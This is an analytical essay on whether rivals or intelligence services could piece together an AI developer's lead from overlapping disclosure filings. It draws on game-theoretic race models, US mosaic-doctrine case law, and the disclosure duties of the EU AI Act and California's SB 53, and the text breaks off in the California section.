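# The mosaic effect across overlapping AI disclosure laws

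## What an AI lead is and why its size matters to rivals

The mosaic effect is the knowledge gained by combining items that each reveal little alone. The idea comes from American secrecy law, and it is now relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable models must report, or will soon have to report, to the European Commission, California, New York and the Chinese regulator. The reports are due at different times and mostly use coarse terms, such as a category, a range, a summary, or a yes or no. A reader who collected all of them might still learn something that no developer meant to publish, such as how far ahead of its rivals a developer is.

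An AI lead is the time, measured in months, by which one developer reaches a given level of capability before another. If one company has a model that can do a certain research task in January, and its rival has one in July, the lead is six months. The size of a lead depends on which capability is measured, since a company can be eight months ahead in mathematics and even with everyone else in writing. Its full length is known only once the second developer reaches the same level. Until then, an outsider can state a minimum and forecast the rest. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the developer of the Claude models, gives a minimum when it puts the best American systems "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones.

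### Released, internal and resource leads

People use "lead" for three different gaps between AI developers. A released lead is the gap between the models that two developers sell or publish. An internal lead is the gap between the best models each has working inside the company. A resource lead is the gap in what they need to build their next models, chiefly chips, money and skilled staff.

Anyone can measure the released lead almost completely by buying access to both models, running them on the same tests and comparing their launch dates, but much of the internal lead stays hidden. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) point out that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months inside the company before release, while staff tested and refined them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model, still months from release, that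 had achieved gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Delaney and Acharya think the gap between internal and released models could widen, because a company has little reason to sell competitors a model that speeds up its own research, and some systems may never be released.

The company that releases a model second may have had the capability first. Suppose company A releases a model three months before company B releases an equal one. If A tested its model for two months and B tested for eight, B had the capability three months before A. An observer who knows only the launch dates would wrongly conclude that A had the internal lead. To correct that mistake, the observer would need to know how long each company tested its model, which a disclosure law might well cover.

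Products reveal least about the resource lead, because a model on sale today does not show how many chips will train its successor. The resource lead can also differ widely from the lead in released models. Anthropic's paper *2028* describes Chinese laboratories as close behind on model intelligence, yet it cites an analysis that projects Huawei will produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and campaigns for tighter export controls on chips, so its paper is better evidence of how a developer thinks about leads than of their true size. To convert a ratio of chips into a lead in months, an observer must estimate how much sooner the extra chips will produce the next model, and that estimate may be badly wrong.

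### What an observer would do with the figure

The relevant observers are rival developers and intelligence services. A lead is the difference between two dates, and a rival developer already knows its own date exactly. An intelligence service may have to estimate both, but it can intercept, recruit and steal, which a company cannot lawfully do.

Either side might change its spending once it learns the size of the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recall in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority while his government underestimated Soviet progress. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed the mistake. Eisenhower then raised the programme's priority, and the first American satellite flew in January 1958.

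A developer might also cut safety work if its lead is small. With a rival eight months behind, it can spend another month testing before a launch and stay well ahead, but with a rival three weeks behind, the same delay would lose it first place. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race between American and Chinese laboratories to push companies to release models faster without prudent safety measures, and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

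An intelligence service can use the size of the lead to judge whether stealing a model is worthwhile. Delaney and Acharya observe that a thief who waits for a model's public release before stealing it remains a follower, and that only the internal models would bring it to the front. With training runs approaching a billion dollars, theft presumably becomes more attractive as the internal lead grows, and is hardly worth the risk when the lead is short. The service can also use the figure to advise its government's negotiators. Anthropic wants the United States to hold a lead of 12 to 24 months and argues that talks with China on AI safety go best when the American advantage is large. A Chinese negotiator who knew that the lead was actually four months would probably concede less.

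### What happens in race models when rivals know where they stand

Several economists and philosophers have asked whether it is dangerous for competitors to know each other's position. The simplest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. It then picks a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, from 0 (the team does not mind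 who succeeds) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team gains by skimping on precautions.

The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team would want to change on its own, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

- When no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses the safety level μ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller.
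- When each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a ceiling of 1, so the weak teams are the ones that take risks.
- When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and it chooses Δ/*e*, up to 1, where Δ is the gap between it and the runner-up.

In the case of full knowledge the size of the gap sets the danger directly. At full enmity a gap of 0.3 leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster, and a gap of 1 leaves none. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

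| Enmity *e* | Weight of skill μ | Nobody knows anything | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. Real developers know roughly what they can do, so the last two columns are the more relevant comparison. In the first two rows, knowing rivals' capabilities as well raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues explain that when each team knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. When teams also know each other's capabilities, a close runner-up is enough to make the winner reckless.

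The formulas explain why the last row shows the opposite result. Under shared knowledge, the leader takes full precautions once its gap reaches the level of enmity, *e*. Under private knowledge, a team in a two-team race does so only once its own capability reaches 1 + *e*. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 therefore halves the first threshold but lowers the second only from 2 to 1.5. So when enmity is moderate and skill counts for little, teams keep cutting corners unless they can see a clear gap.

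All of this assumes that the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues drop that assumption. They take two states with the same trade-off between safety and performance, but they let luck into the result: state *i*, with performance *k*ᵢ, beats state *j* with probability

exp(*m k*ᵢ) / [exp(*m k*ᵢ) + exp(*m k*ⱼ)].

The parameter *m*, called the decisiveness of the race, determines how much a performance advantage raises the chance of winning. A competitor with an advantage of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time at *m* = 1, about 65 per cent at *m* = 6 and about 88 per cent at *m* = 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the one Armstrong and colleagues solved.

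When luck also affects who wins, complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but shared knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in decisive races between hostile states. In the plotted example (μ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), the order switches at *m* = 6. As decisiveness falls, cutting precautions gains closely matched rivals little, and if they know each other's capability, both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability become careful more slowly, because a weak state still fears that it faces a strong one.

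Across the two papers, the effect of knowing a rival's position depends on a few assumptions. This knowledge raises the risk of disaster if small advantages decide the race, losing is almost as bad as a disaster, and the rivals turn out to be close. It lowers the risk if luck plays a large part or the gap turns out to be wide. Armstrong and colleagues add the case in which enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters more than skill. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, likewise find that a laggard that is not very capable, or only moderately hostile, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up.

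It is hard to tell which set of assumptions fits AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues say decisiveness is difficult to quantify, but they expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Current AI development looks much like that. Anthropic describes model performance as improving predictably with computing power and data, which leaves less room for luck than there was in the early search for an atomic bomb. If that description is right, the dangerous case deserves more weight than the reassuring one.

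The historical cases in the same paper were chosen to illustrate its model, so they test it only weakly. One of them, however, shows that an observer can act on a figure that is precise and false. The models don't allow for this, because in them each side learns either the truth or nothing. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States built its own quickly, and by 1961, when it learned that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had 4.

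Knowledge can also reduce danger by letting rivals slow down together, which neither paper covers. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) followed a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for developers to pace their work. In the paper's model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* below 1. If both firms hold to *g*, they run no risk. But each firm sees the other's progress only when the other deploys it, after a lag *L*. A firm that secretly develops at full speed for the whole lag gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. With a six-month lag and safety research at half the maximum speed, the lead is three months of full-speed development.

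In this model, firms cannot sustain an arrangement to hold back when the risk of disaster is low. When the risk is high enough, they can sustain one whatever the lag, and at intermediate risk they can do so only if the lag stays below a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for instance through an outside evaluator who works inside the company. However, their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), shows that faster news about a rival can also undermine restraint. It studies firms that doubt whether their rival is rational enough to stop at all. At intermediate levels of trust, faster news can at first destroy an equilibrium in which both firms stop early, because each prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

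### When only one side knows

In the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, either all competitors know their rivals' capabilities or none do. The information is one-sided when an observer pieces together a developer's lead from filings. The observer learns something about the developer, but the developer learns nothing new about the observer and may not realise that anyone has combined the filings. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage and voluntary disclosure out of their model but name both as extensions.

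In the shared-knowledge case of *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader sets its precautions by the gap it sees, taking just enough risk to keep the runner-up from competing. A leader who cannot see the gap has to choose by its own capability alone, while the observer knows how far it would have to cut its own precautions to win. Neither paper shows whether this leads to more disasters or fewer.

Research on ordinary contests, which involve no shared disaster, comes closer to modelling one-sided knowledge. In *Know thy enemy*, an article from the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen, the contestant with the more accurate signal about its rival wins more often for the same expected effort, and being watched does not harm the rival. *Spying in Contests* (Chen, 2017) finds that contestants gain from partly informative spying but not from perfect spying. This suggests that a rough estimate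 of a lead can be useful, though in both works the hidden information is how much the rival values the prize, not how far it has progressed.

*Chasing Contests* (Chen and Liu, 2024) models secret progress. A leader needs one more breakthrough to win and a chaser needs two, and the leader learns of the chaser's first success only if the organiser announces it. An announcement makes the leader start work sooner, which lowers the chaser's expected gain from continuing. The chaser never gives up earlier when its progress is hidden than when it is public, and sometimes continues for longer. The model assumes a leader who tends to procrastinate, which is an odd assumption for an AI company in 2026, but the mechanism does not seem to depend on procrastination, because a chaser has reason to fear any leader who can see its progress.

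How much this matters for the disclosure laws depends on how precise an estimate the filings allow. Suppose a developer tells one authority, in a summary for January to March, that it has begun to use a model stronger than any it sells. It tells another authority, in answer to a yes-or-no question, that it was not yet using such a model on 15 March. The model goes on sale on 1 September. From the summary and the launch date, an observer learns that the developer began using the model between five and eight months before the public could. The yes-or-no answer on its own gives no starting date. Together, the two reports narrow the range to between five and five and a half months, and a rival that knows when it began using its own equivalent model can use that range to estimate the internal lead. The question is whether the real filings in Europe, California, New York and China fit together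 like this, closely enough for an observer to learn more than it could without them.

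## The mosaic doctrine in classification and freedom-of-information law

Since the 1970s, government agencies have argued in American courts that they can withhold a fact that looks harmless because a foreign spy could combine it with other facts to learn a secret. Lawyers call this argument the mosaic doctrine. The decisions show how the argument works, where it is weak, and how seldom judges have asked agencies to prove it.

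Most of the disputes arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute keeps secret, and Exemption 7 covers law-enforcement records whose release would probably interfere with an investigation or cause certain other harms. The agency has to prove that an exemption applies, and the court must decide the matter afresh instead of deferring to the agency.

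### What the courts decided

Victor Marchetti left the CIA in 1969 after almost 14 years and began to write about it. He had signed an agreement when he joined not to disclose classified information, and in 1972 the government sued to make him show the agency his writing before he published it. He argued that the First Amendment forbids such censorship. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the agreement, but only for classified information that was not already public.

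The court uses the mosaic idea to explain why judges should not ask whether the agency classified an item correctly. It reasons that the importance of one fact often depends on many others, so what looks "trivial to the uninformed" may matter a great deal to a reader with a wider view, which judges lack. Judge Craven accepted the result but not the ban on review. He would have presumed that a classification was reasonable and let the challenger overturn it with clear and convincing evidence.

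The doctrine therefore began as an argument about who should decide. The Fourth Circuit did not work out what a spy could deduce from any particular passage. When Marchetti's book was ready, the CIA demanded 339 deletions, then reduced the number to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers, according to *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, an entry in the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The CIA probably had not analysed each deletion carefully, since it gave up about half of them in negotiation.

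In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, because they believed it had collected their international cables and calls without a warrant. Other agencies had given the NSA watchlists naming about 1,200 Americans, and the protesters wanted a yes or no answer on whether it had acquired their messages. The government invoked the state secrets privilege, which keeps sensitive evidence out of a lawsuit altogether.

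The trial judge in *Halkin* upheld the privilege for one interception programme, Minaret, but not for another, Shamrock, because so much about Shamrock was already public. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld it for both. The public accounts of Shamrock had not identified the targets, and the court thought their names would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. It compared intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces. The protesters' claim failed because they could not prove that their messages had been intercepted without an answer from the government.

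The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed the doctrine in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA research programme on brainwashing and interrogation that ran from 1953 to 1966. Some of its researchers secretly gave people LSD and other drugs, and at least two people died. In 1977 two requesters asked the CIA who had done the research and where. The CIA named the 59 institutions that agreed to be named, but withheld the names of the other institutions and all 185 researchers.

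The U.S. Supreme Court let the agency withhold both sets of names. It held that the researchers were "intelligence sources", whom a statute required the Director of Central Intelligence to protect. The institutions were not sources in that sense, but an observer who knew the project and learned that a particular university had taken part could often work out which of its scientists had done the research. The U.S. Department of Justice had asked for this rule in its brief, arguing that to protect a source the Director must also withhold innocuous facts from which a hostile service could infer who the source was. As another example, the Court said that if a foreign government learned that the CIA subscribed to an obscure Eastern European technical journal, it could stop the agency from getting anything useful from the journal.

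Of the decisions discussed here, *Sims* has the most convincing inference because it is short and easy to follow. But the Court also relied on the Director's knowledge, saying that his decisions deserve "great deference" because he, unlike judges, knows "the whole picture". Justices Marshall and Brennan agreed with the result but objected that the majority had stretched the term "intelligence source" and had ignored Exemption 1, under which a court checks whether the government classified a document properly. The U.S. Department of Justice noted that the CIA had declassified the information years before, so the mosaic argument protected names that the agency no longer treated as classified.

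The boldest use of the doctrine followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government detained more than 700 people on immigration charges, 134 on federal criminal charges, and an undisclosed number as material witnesses, people whom a judge thought to have relevant information. Civil liberties groups asked for the names of the detainees and their lawyers, and the dates and places of arrest, detention and release. The trial judge ordered the Department of Justice to release the names. She held that an agency could use the mosaic argument only under Exemption 1, but this was a law-enforcement case under Exemption 7.

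In the D.C. Circuit's *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2003), two of three judges reversed that order and let the department withhold all the disputed information. They reasoned that terrorist groups knew where their own members had been in September 2001, so a group with a complete list of detainees could see which members the government had found and which places and subjects the investigation was concentrating on. The majority gave weight to the list's completeness because the plaintiffs had asked for every name. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2004, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported in *Detainee names stay secret to protect 'national security'* (2004).

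Judge Tatel dissented. The government had conceded in a sworn statement that some detainees had turned out to know nothing useful, and he could not see what terrorists would learn from the names of people they had never heard of. He also objected that the government had treated every kind of information alike. A release date reveals much less about an investigation than a place of arrest, yet the government had given no reason for withholding release dates.

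The government lost in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft* (2002), which concerned some of the same detainees. It had closed every deportation hearing in what it called "special interest" cases, and newspapers sued to get in. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, accepted that judges should defer to the government on terrorism but held that the First Amendment forbids a blanket closure. The court worried that the government could use the mosaic argument to close any hearing on any subject, but it still let officials ask for secrecy case by case.

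In the same year another appeals court, the Third Circuit, upheld the same closures in *North Jersey Media Group v. Ashcroft*. It called the government's predictions speculative "to some degree" but deferred to them. Just Security's *Bulk Data Collection and the Mosaic Theory* highlights an unusual step in the court's reasoning, that evidence the government does not present at a hearing could also help terrorists, because they could infer from the gap what investigators had not yet found.

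None of these courts doubted that an adversary can combine facts. The Sixth Circuit ruled for the newspapers because the public has a constitutional right to attend such hearings. The D.C. Circuit distinguished its own case, reasoning that nobody has a constitutional right to see investigation files. The outcomes depended on the strength of the public's claim to the information and on how closely the judges were willing to examine the government's argument.

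### Classification by compilation and the open-data policy

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in December 2009, tells federal officials what they may classify. Its section 1.7(e) contains the rule of classification by compilation. Officials may classify a collection of individually unclassified items if, together, they reveal an additional association or relationship that meets two conditions:

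1. The association meets the order's ordinary standards for classification.
2. The individual items do not already reveal it.

Suppose a regiment's fuel order, leave calendar and ferry booking are all unclassified, but anyone who reads the three together can tell when the regiment will leave for a war zone. Officials may classify the set. If the ferry booking alone gives the date and destination, the set does not meet the second condition because it reveals nothing new.

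*Defense and Deference* (Perlin, 2020) sets out the tests that the first condition brings in. An authorised official must make the decision. The federal government must own, produce or control the information, which must also fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources, or scientific and technological matters that relate to national security. The official must expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. An official who follows section 1.7(e) therefore has the whole collection available and can identify what it reveals. In the court cases, an agency had to show much less, since it could withhold a single item because of other items that it did not have to identify.

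In May 2013 the White House Office of Management and Budget addressed the same risk in memorandum M-13-13, which directed agencies to publish more of their data in machine-readable formats. The memorandum used "mosaic effect" for the risk that a dataset that identifies nobody by itself could identify someone, or threaten security, when combined with other available information. Before releasing potentially sensitive data, agencies had to consider what was already public, in any medium and from any source, and could release less detail if the combination looked risky.

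M-13-13 required agencies to look for an actual combination of data, which was more than most courts had required. But it covered only public data, so an agency could carry out the check faithfully and still miss what a foreign intelligence service might do with stolen files, or what a company might do with its own internal records.

### The argument, premise by premise

Behind both the court decisions and the written rules is an argument with five premises:

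1. An observer can link this item to other items.
2. Some observer holds the other items or can get them.
3. The combination reveals something that the observer did not know.
4. That knowledge does harm.
5. Withholding this item would prevent the harm.

The conclusion depends on all five premises, which makes the argument weaker than it sounds. If each premise is 80 per cent likely to be true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33 per cent. Courts generally accept an agency's explanation if it appears "logical" or "plausible", even though a conclusion that depends on five plausible steps can easily be improbable.

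To link two items, an observer needs something they share, such as a name, a date or a project. In *Sims* the link was obvious because the scientists worked at the institutions. In other cases a link exists but misleads the observer. Tatel imagined that the government had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago. Terrorists who read the list of detainees would wrongly conclude that investigators were concentrating on Detroit. An observer of AI companies could make a similar mistake by treating a filing about one model as evidence about another.

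Whether anyone holds the other pieces depends on who the observer is. The D.C. Circuit could at least say that the terrorist groups already knew their own members' movements. The same court had been less demanding in *Halperin v. CIA* (1980), which Schulhofer describes in *Access to National Security Information Under the US Freedom of Information Act*. The CIA had refused to reveal how much it paid in legal fees. The judges saw no apparent way the sums could endanger national security, but they let the agency withhold them because, with "other small leads", they might help someone identify a covert transaction. The court made this ruling without requiring anyone to say what the leads were or who had them.

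In *Bassiouni v. CIA* (2004), the Seventh Circuit, another appeals court, went further. It accepted that the CIA could withhold even information from public sources without separating out the harmless parts, because its reviewers might miss a clue that a foreign intelligence service would notice. As Schulhofer points out, this extends secrecy to dangers that the government's own experts might not notice. No evidence could then count against the second premise.

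Novelty is also hard to establish. The trial judge in the detainee case thought that terrorist groups probably already knew which of their members were in custody. The D.C. Circuit answered that it could not assess that likelihood, and that a complete list would in any case confirm what the groups suspected. Confirmation does have value, and the Fourth Circuit had similarly held that rumours about a secret do not entitle a former official to confirm them. But an observer who is already 95 per cent sure of something gains far less from confirmation than one who had no idea. An account of the third premise therefore has to state what the observer believed beforehand, and the detainee decision contains no such estimate.

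The standard for harm varied from case to case. In *Sims*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on a general harm. It feared that future sources would refuse to talk if a judge might later expose them, regardless of what releasing these particular names would do. In the detainee case, the statute allowed withholding only if release "could reasonably be expected" to interfere with the investigation. Tatel noticed that the official had sworn only that the names "may reveal details" about it. That is a much lower standard, because almost any fact may reveal something.

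The last premise fails if the observer can complete the picture by another route. The detainees were free to tell anyone about their arrest, and the government had itself announced several arrests, including that of José Padilla, with names, dates and places. The majority replied that very few detainees had come forward and that a handful of announcements does not amount to a full list. Both points are fair, and they show that the answer depends on which routes people actually use. The doctrine also makes it hard for an agency to defend withholding a single item. Withholding one piece out of a thousand rarely hides the picture, so an agency that takes the doctrine seriously will tend to withhold them all. That may be why the mosaic argument so often supports blanket secrecy.

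### Whether anyone can check a mosaic claim

David Pozen made the best-known criticism in a 2005 *Yale Law Journal* article, whose abstract appears in Free Government Information's *New paper on "The Mosaic Theory"*. He thought the theory essentially valid but argued that agencies had applied it in ways that nobody could disprove, that conflicted with the text and purpose of the Freedom of Information Act, and that invited abuse and overbreadth. Agencies had begun to assert it more aggressively after September 2001. Pozen wanted judges to depart from precedent and examine mosaic claims more strictly.

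Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, called the theory uncontroversial as a claim about the world, that insignificant facts can become significant in combination. It becomes controversial when a government uses it to justify an action, such as withholding records, silencing a former employee or collecting information about citizens. The claim about the world shows little more than that the first three of the five premises could be true, but justifying an action requires all five to be true of a particular item.

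The government usually replies that a judge cannot test those premises, because the evidence for them consists of other secrets. This reply has some force, since showing exactly how a foreign service would use a fact might require an agency to describe what that service already knows and how the agency found out. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Sims* that even explaining why something must stay secret could convey valuable information. A court also cannot undo a mistaken disclosure the way it can later reverse a mistaken decision to withhold.

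The critics have a good answer to part of this. Tatel wrote that asking an agency to explain its reasons is different from overruling its judgement, and that the agency could explain sensitive reasons to the judge privately. Schulhofer adds that judges in criminal trials have handled large quantities of classified material with no recorded mishaps, and that officials have their own reasons for secrecy, including hiding mistakes. He also says that disclosures under the Act have caused no known damage to national security. That last point is weaker than it looks, because the public would probably never hear of it if a foreign service used a released document to complete a picture. The absence of known damage is therefore as hard to interpret as the agencies' predictions of harm.

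Perlin assessed the written explanations that agencies gave courts in Exemption 1 cases and compared them with the outcomes. When the explanation was substandard, the courts in her study still upheld the government's claim 76.2 per cent of the time, and the quality of the explanation had no statistically significant effect on the outcome. Her figures cover national security claims in general, so they do not give a success rate for mosaic arguments. They also do not show that the upheld claims were false, since an agency can have a good reason to withhold information and explain it badly.

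One of her examples suggests that closer inspection may find records withheld without good reason. The *Washington Post* sued the Department of Defense for 2,000 documents about the failed 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. Seven years into the case, a court-appointed expert reviewed a sample and questioned several of the refusals. The department then released numerous documents, including the text of an Associated Press news report. Courts have occasionally rejected a mosaic argument outright, as a federal court in California did in *Gerstein v. Department of Justice* (2005), but Schulhofer finds that they have usually accepted it.

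For the question of AI leads, these results mean that the number of government victories is poor evidence that mosaics work, because a court that upholds a claim without testing it adds no evidence beyond the agency's own prediction. The decisions do show how the argument is structured, and they contain a few inferences, like the one in *Sims*, that a reader can check. To learn whether people succeed in assembling secrets from scattered records, researchers have to examine attempts to do it.

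### From state secrets to company reports

AI developers cannot simply invoke the doctrine. Executive Order 13526 applies only to information that the federal government owns, produces or controls. The Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential business information, but it applies only to federal agencies, and none of the four authorities that receive AI reports is one. A developer concerned about the mosaic effect therefore has to rely mainly on the redaction clauses in the AI laws.

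The holder of the secret is also different. Judges deferred to the CIA and the Department of Justice partly because the Constitution makes the executive branch responsible for national security and partly because an intelligence chief was supposed to know the whole picture. A company has no such constitutional role, and its commercial interest in secrecy is at least as strong as the bureaucratic one that Schulhofer describes. It does have a copy of everything it has filed, while each regulator may see only its own share. But it does not know what its rivals have collected, so its claims about the second premise would be guesses too. A national government might argue on a developer's behalf that the lead is a matter of national security, and American judges would then probably become more deferential again.

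A developer under a disclosure law has less freedom than a government agency to choose what it reveals, because the law sets what it must report and when. The CIA could decide which MKULTRA institutions to name, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that governments sometimes release information deliberately to send a message. If several companies answer the same question for the same period, an observer can compare their answers directly, which supports the first premise. Readers may also trust a company's legally required statements more than its advertising, so such a statement can confirm a rumour as an official acknowledgement does. Omissions may also be informative, and the Third Circuit worried about what terrorists could learn from evidence that the government left out. Similarly, if a company that had to report every new model of a certain kind reported none, a rival could infer that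 there were none.

A competitor is better prepared to interpret an AI developer's filings than the hypothetical spy in most of the court cases. It builds similar systems, knows how long each stage takes, and can compare the other company's filings with the exact dates of its own progress. The second premise, the weak point in *Halperin*, is therefore much easier to defend in the case of AI developers. No court has had to answer the mathematical question of how far the combined filings would narrow a competitor's estimate.

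Showing harm takes more argument for AI disclosures than it did for state secrets. Courts assumed that the country is harmed when a foreign service learns about an American intelligence operation. When a rival learns that a developer is four months ahead, the developer may lose money, but the public is not necessarily harmed. In the race models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Emery-Xu and colleagues, such knowledge can raise or lower the risk of disaster. The public also has an interest in reading the reports, as it had in learning how the government was treating the detainees. The situation is closer to the original cases when a foreign intelligence service uses the same estimate of a developer's lead to decide which model to steal.

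Pozen's objection that nobody can prove a mosaic claim false has less force here, because a developer can check an outsider's estimate against its own records. A developer that believes its filings give away its position could give the published ones to outside analysts, ask them when it first had a certain capability, and compare their answers with the truth. It could then ask a second group the same question without the filings and see how much worse their answers were. The judges in *Halperin* and *Sims* did not ask the CIA for any such test.

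## What the EU, California, New York and China require developers to disclose, and when

The European disclosure rules apply to models, the Californian and New York rules to companies, and the Chinese rules to services the public can use. One authority may therefore learn of a new model before its training starts, while another learns of it around its release.

In the EU, California and New York, the duties depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the EU and ten times that, 10²⁶, in California and New York. China's rules contain no compute threshold.

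### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. Its strictest duties for model developers apply to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

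Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Companies usually learn this early, because they reserve chips for a large training run before it starts. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, developers should therefore estimate their compute before the main training run and notify if the estimate is above the threshold. The guidelines also treat later work on the same underlying model as part of that model's lifecycle, so a developer notifies once per main training run, however many versions it later sells. A notification is therefore a sign that a new run has begun or soon will.

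Developers have some room to argue that the duty starts later, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer that had not yet decided whether to sell a model in Europe might rely on that exclusion and delay notifying. So the date of a notification is good evidence of when a run started only if the developer followed the guidelines.

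The most exact figures are in the technical documentation that Article 53 requires. Annex XI of the Act lists what it must contain, including the model's architecture, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), training compute and training time. A developer must keep the documentation up to date but hands it over only when a regulator asks, usually the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

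Article 53 also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data using the Commission's template. For text, they choose one of three sizes: under a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), from a billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. Most of the largest models presumably belong in the top category, so this answer hardly distinguishes them. Developers also report the month in which they last collected training data, which is more useful to an observer because some of the training must have happened in or after that month.

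Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show the Commission by other means that it complies.

A signatory must write a framework that explains how it assesses and limits serious risks. It must finalize the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office gets access to the framework within five business days. The framework divides each risk into tiers, and the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

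Of all the disclosures under the four regimes, this forecast comes closest to lead information about future models. A rival that read it could compare the dates with its own plans. But each developer defines its own tiers, so two companies' forecasts may refer to different capabilities, and a forecast can be wrong. A developer must publish a summary of its framework only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

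The Code also requires a model report by the day of release. The report covers the model's architecture, capabilities and intended operation, the developer's reasons for finding the risks acceptable, the safeguards, and the role of outside evaluators. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version on time. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. An observer who knows that a signatory followed this advice can infer that a testable version existed about four weeks before launch. This is a weak bound, because the models described by Delaney and Acharya spent months inside their companies.

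The Code sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters), ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and submits a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

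Finally, Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. The Act does not specify when a model must be added. Adding models when the Commission receives their notifications would reveal training runs months before release, whereas waiting until launch would reveal almost nothing that was not already public.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models placed on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

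### California

Governor Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", a person or company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations or has started training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training can push an older model over the threshold. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

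Because the law counts the computing power a developer intends to use, a company with no earlier model of this size falls under it on the first day of training. The definition of the model is narrower and covers only a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. On a literal reading, an unfinished model counts as a frontier model only once its own training has passed that figure, even if its developer fell under the law weeks earlier.

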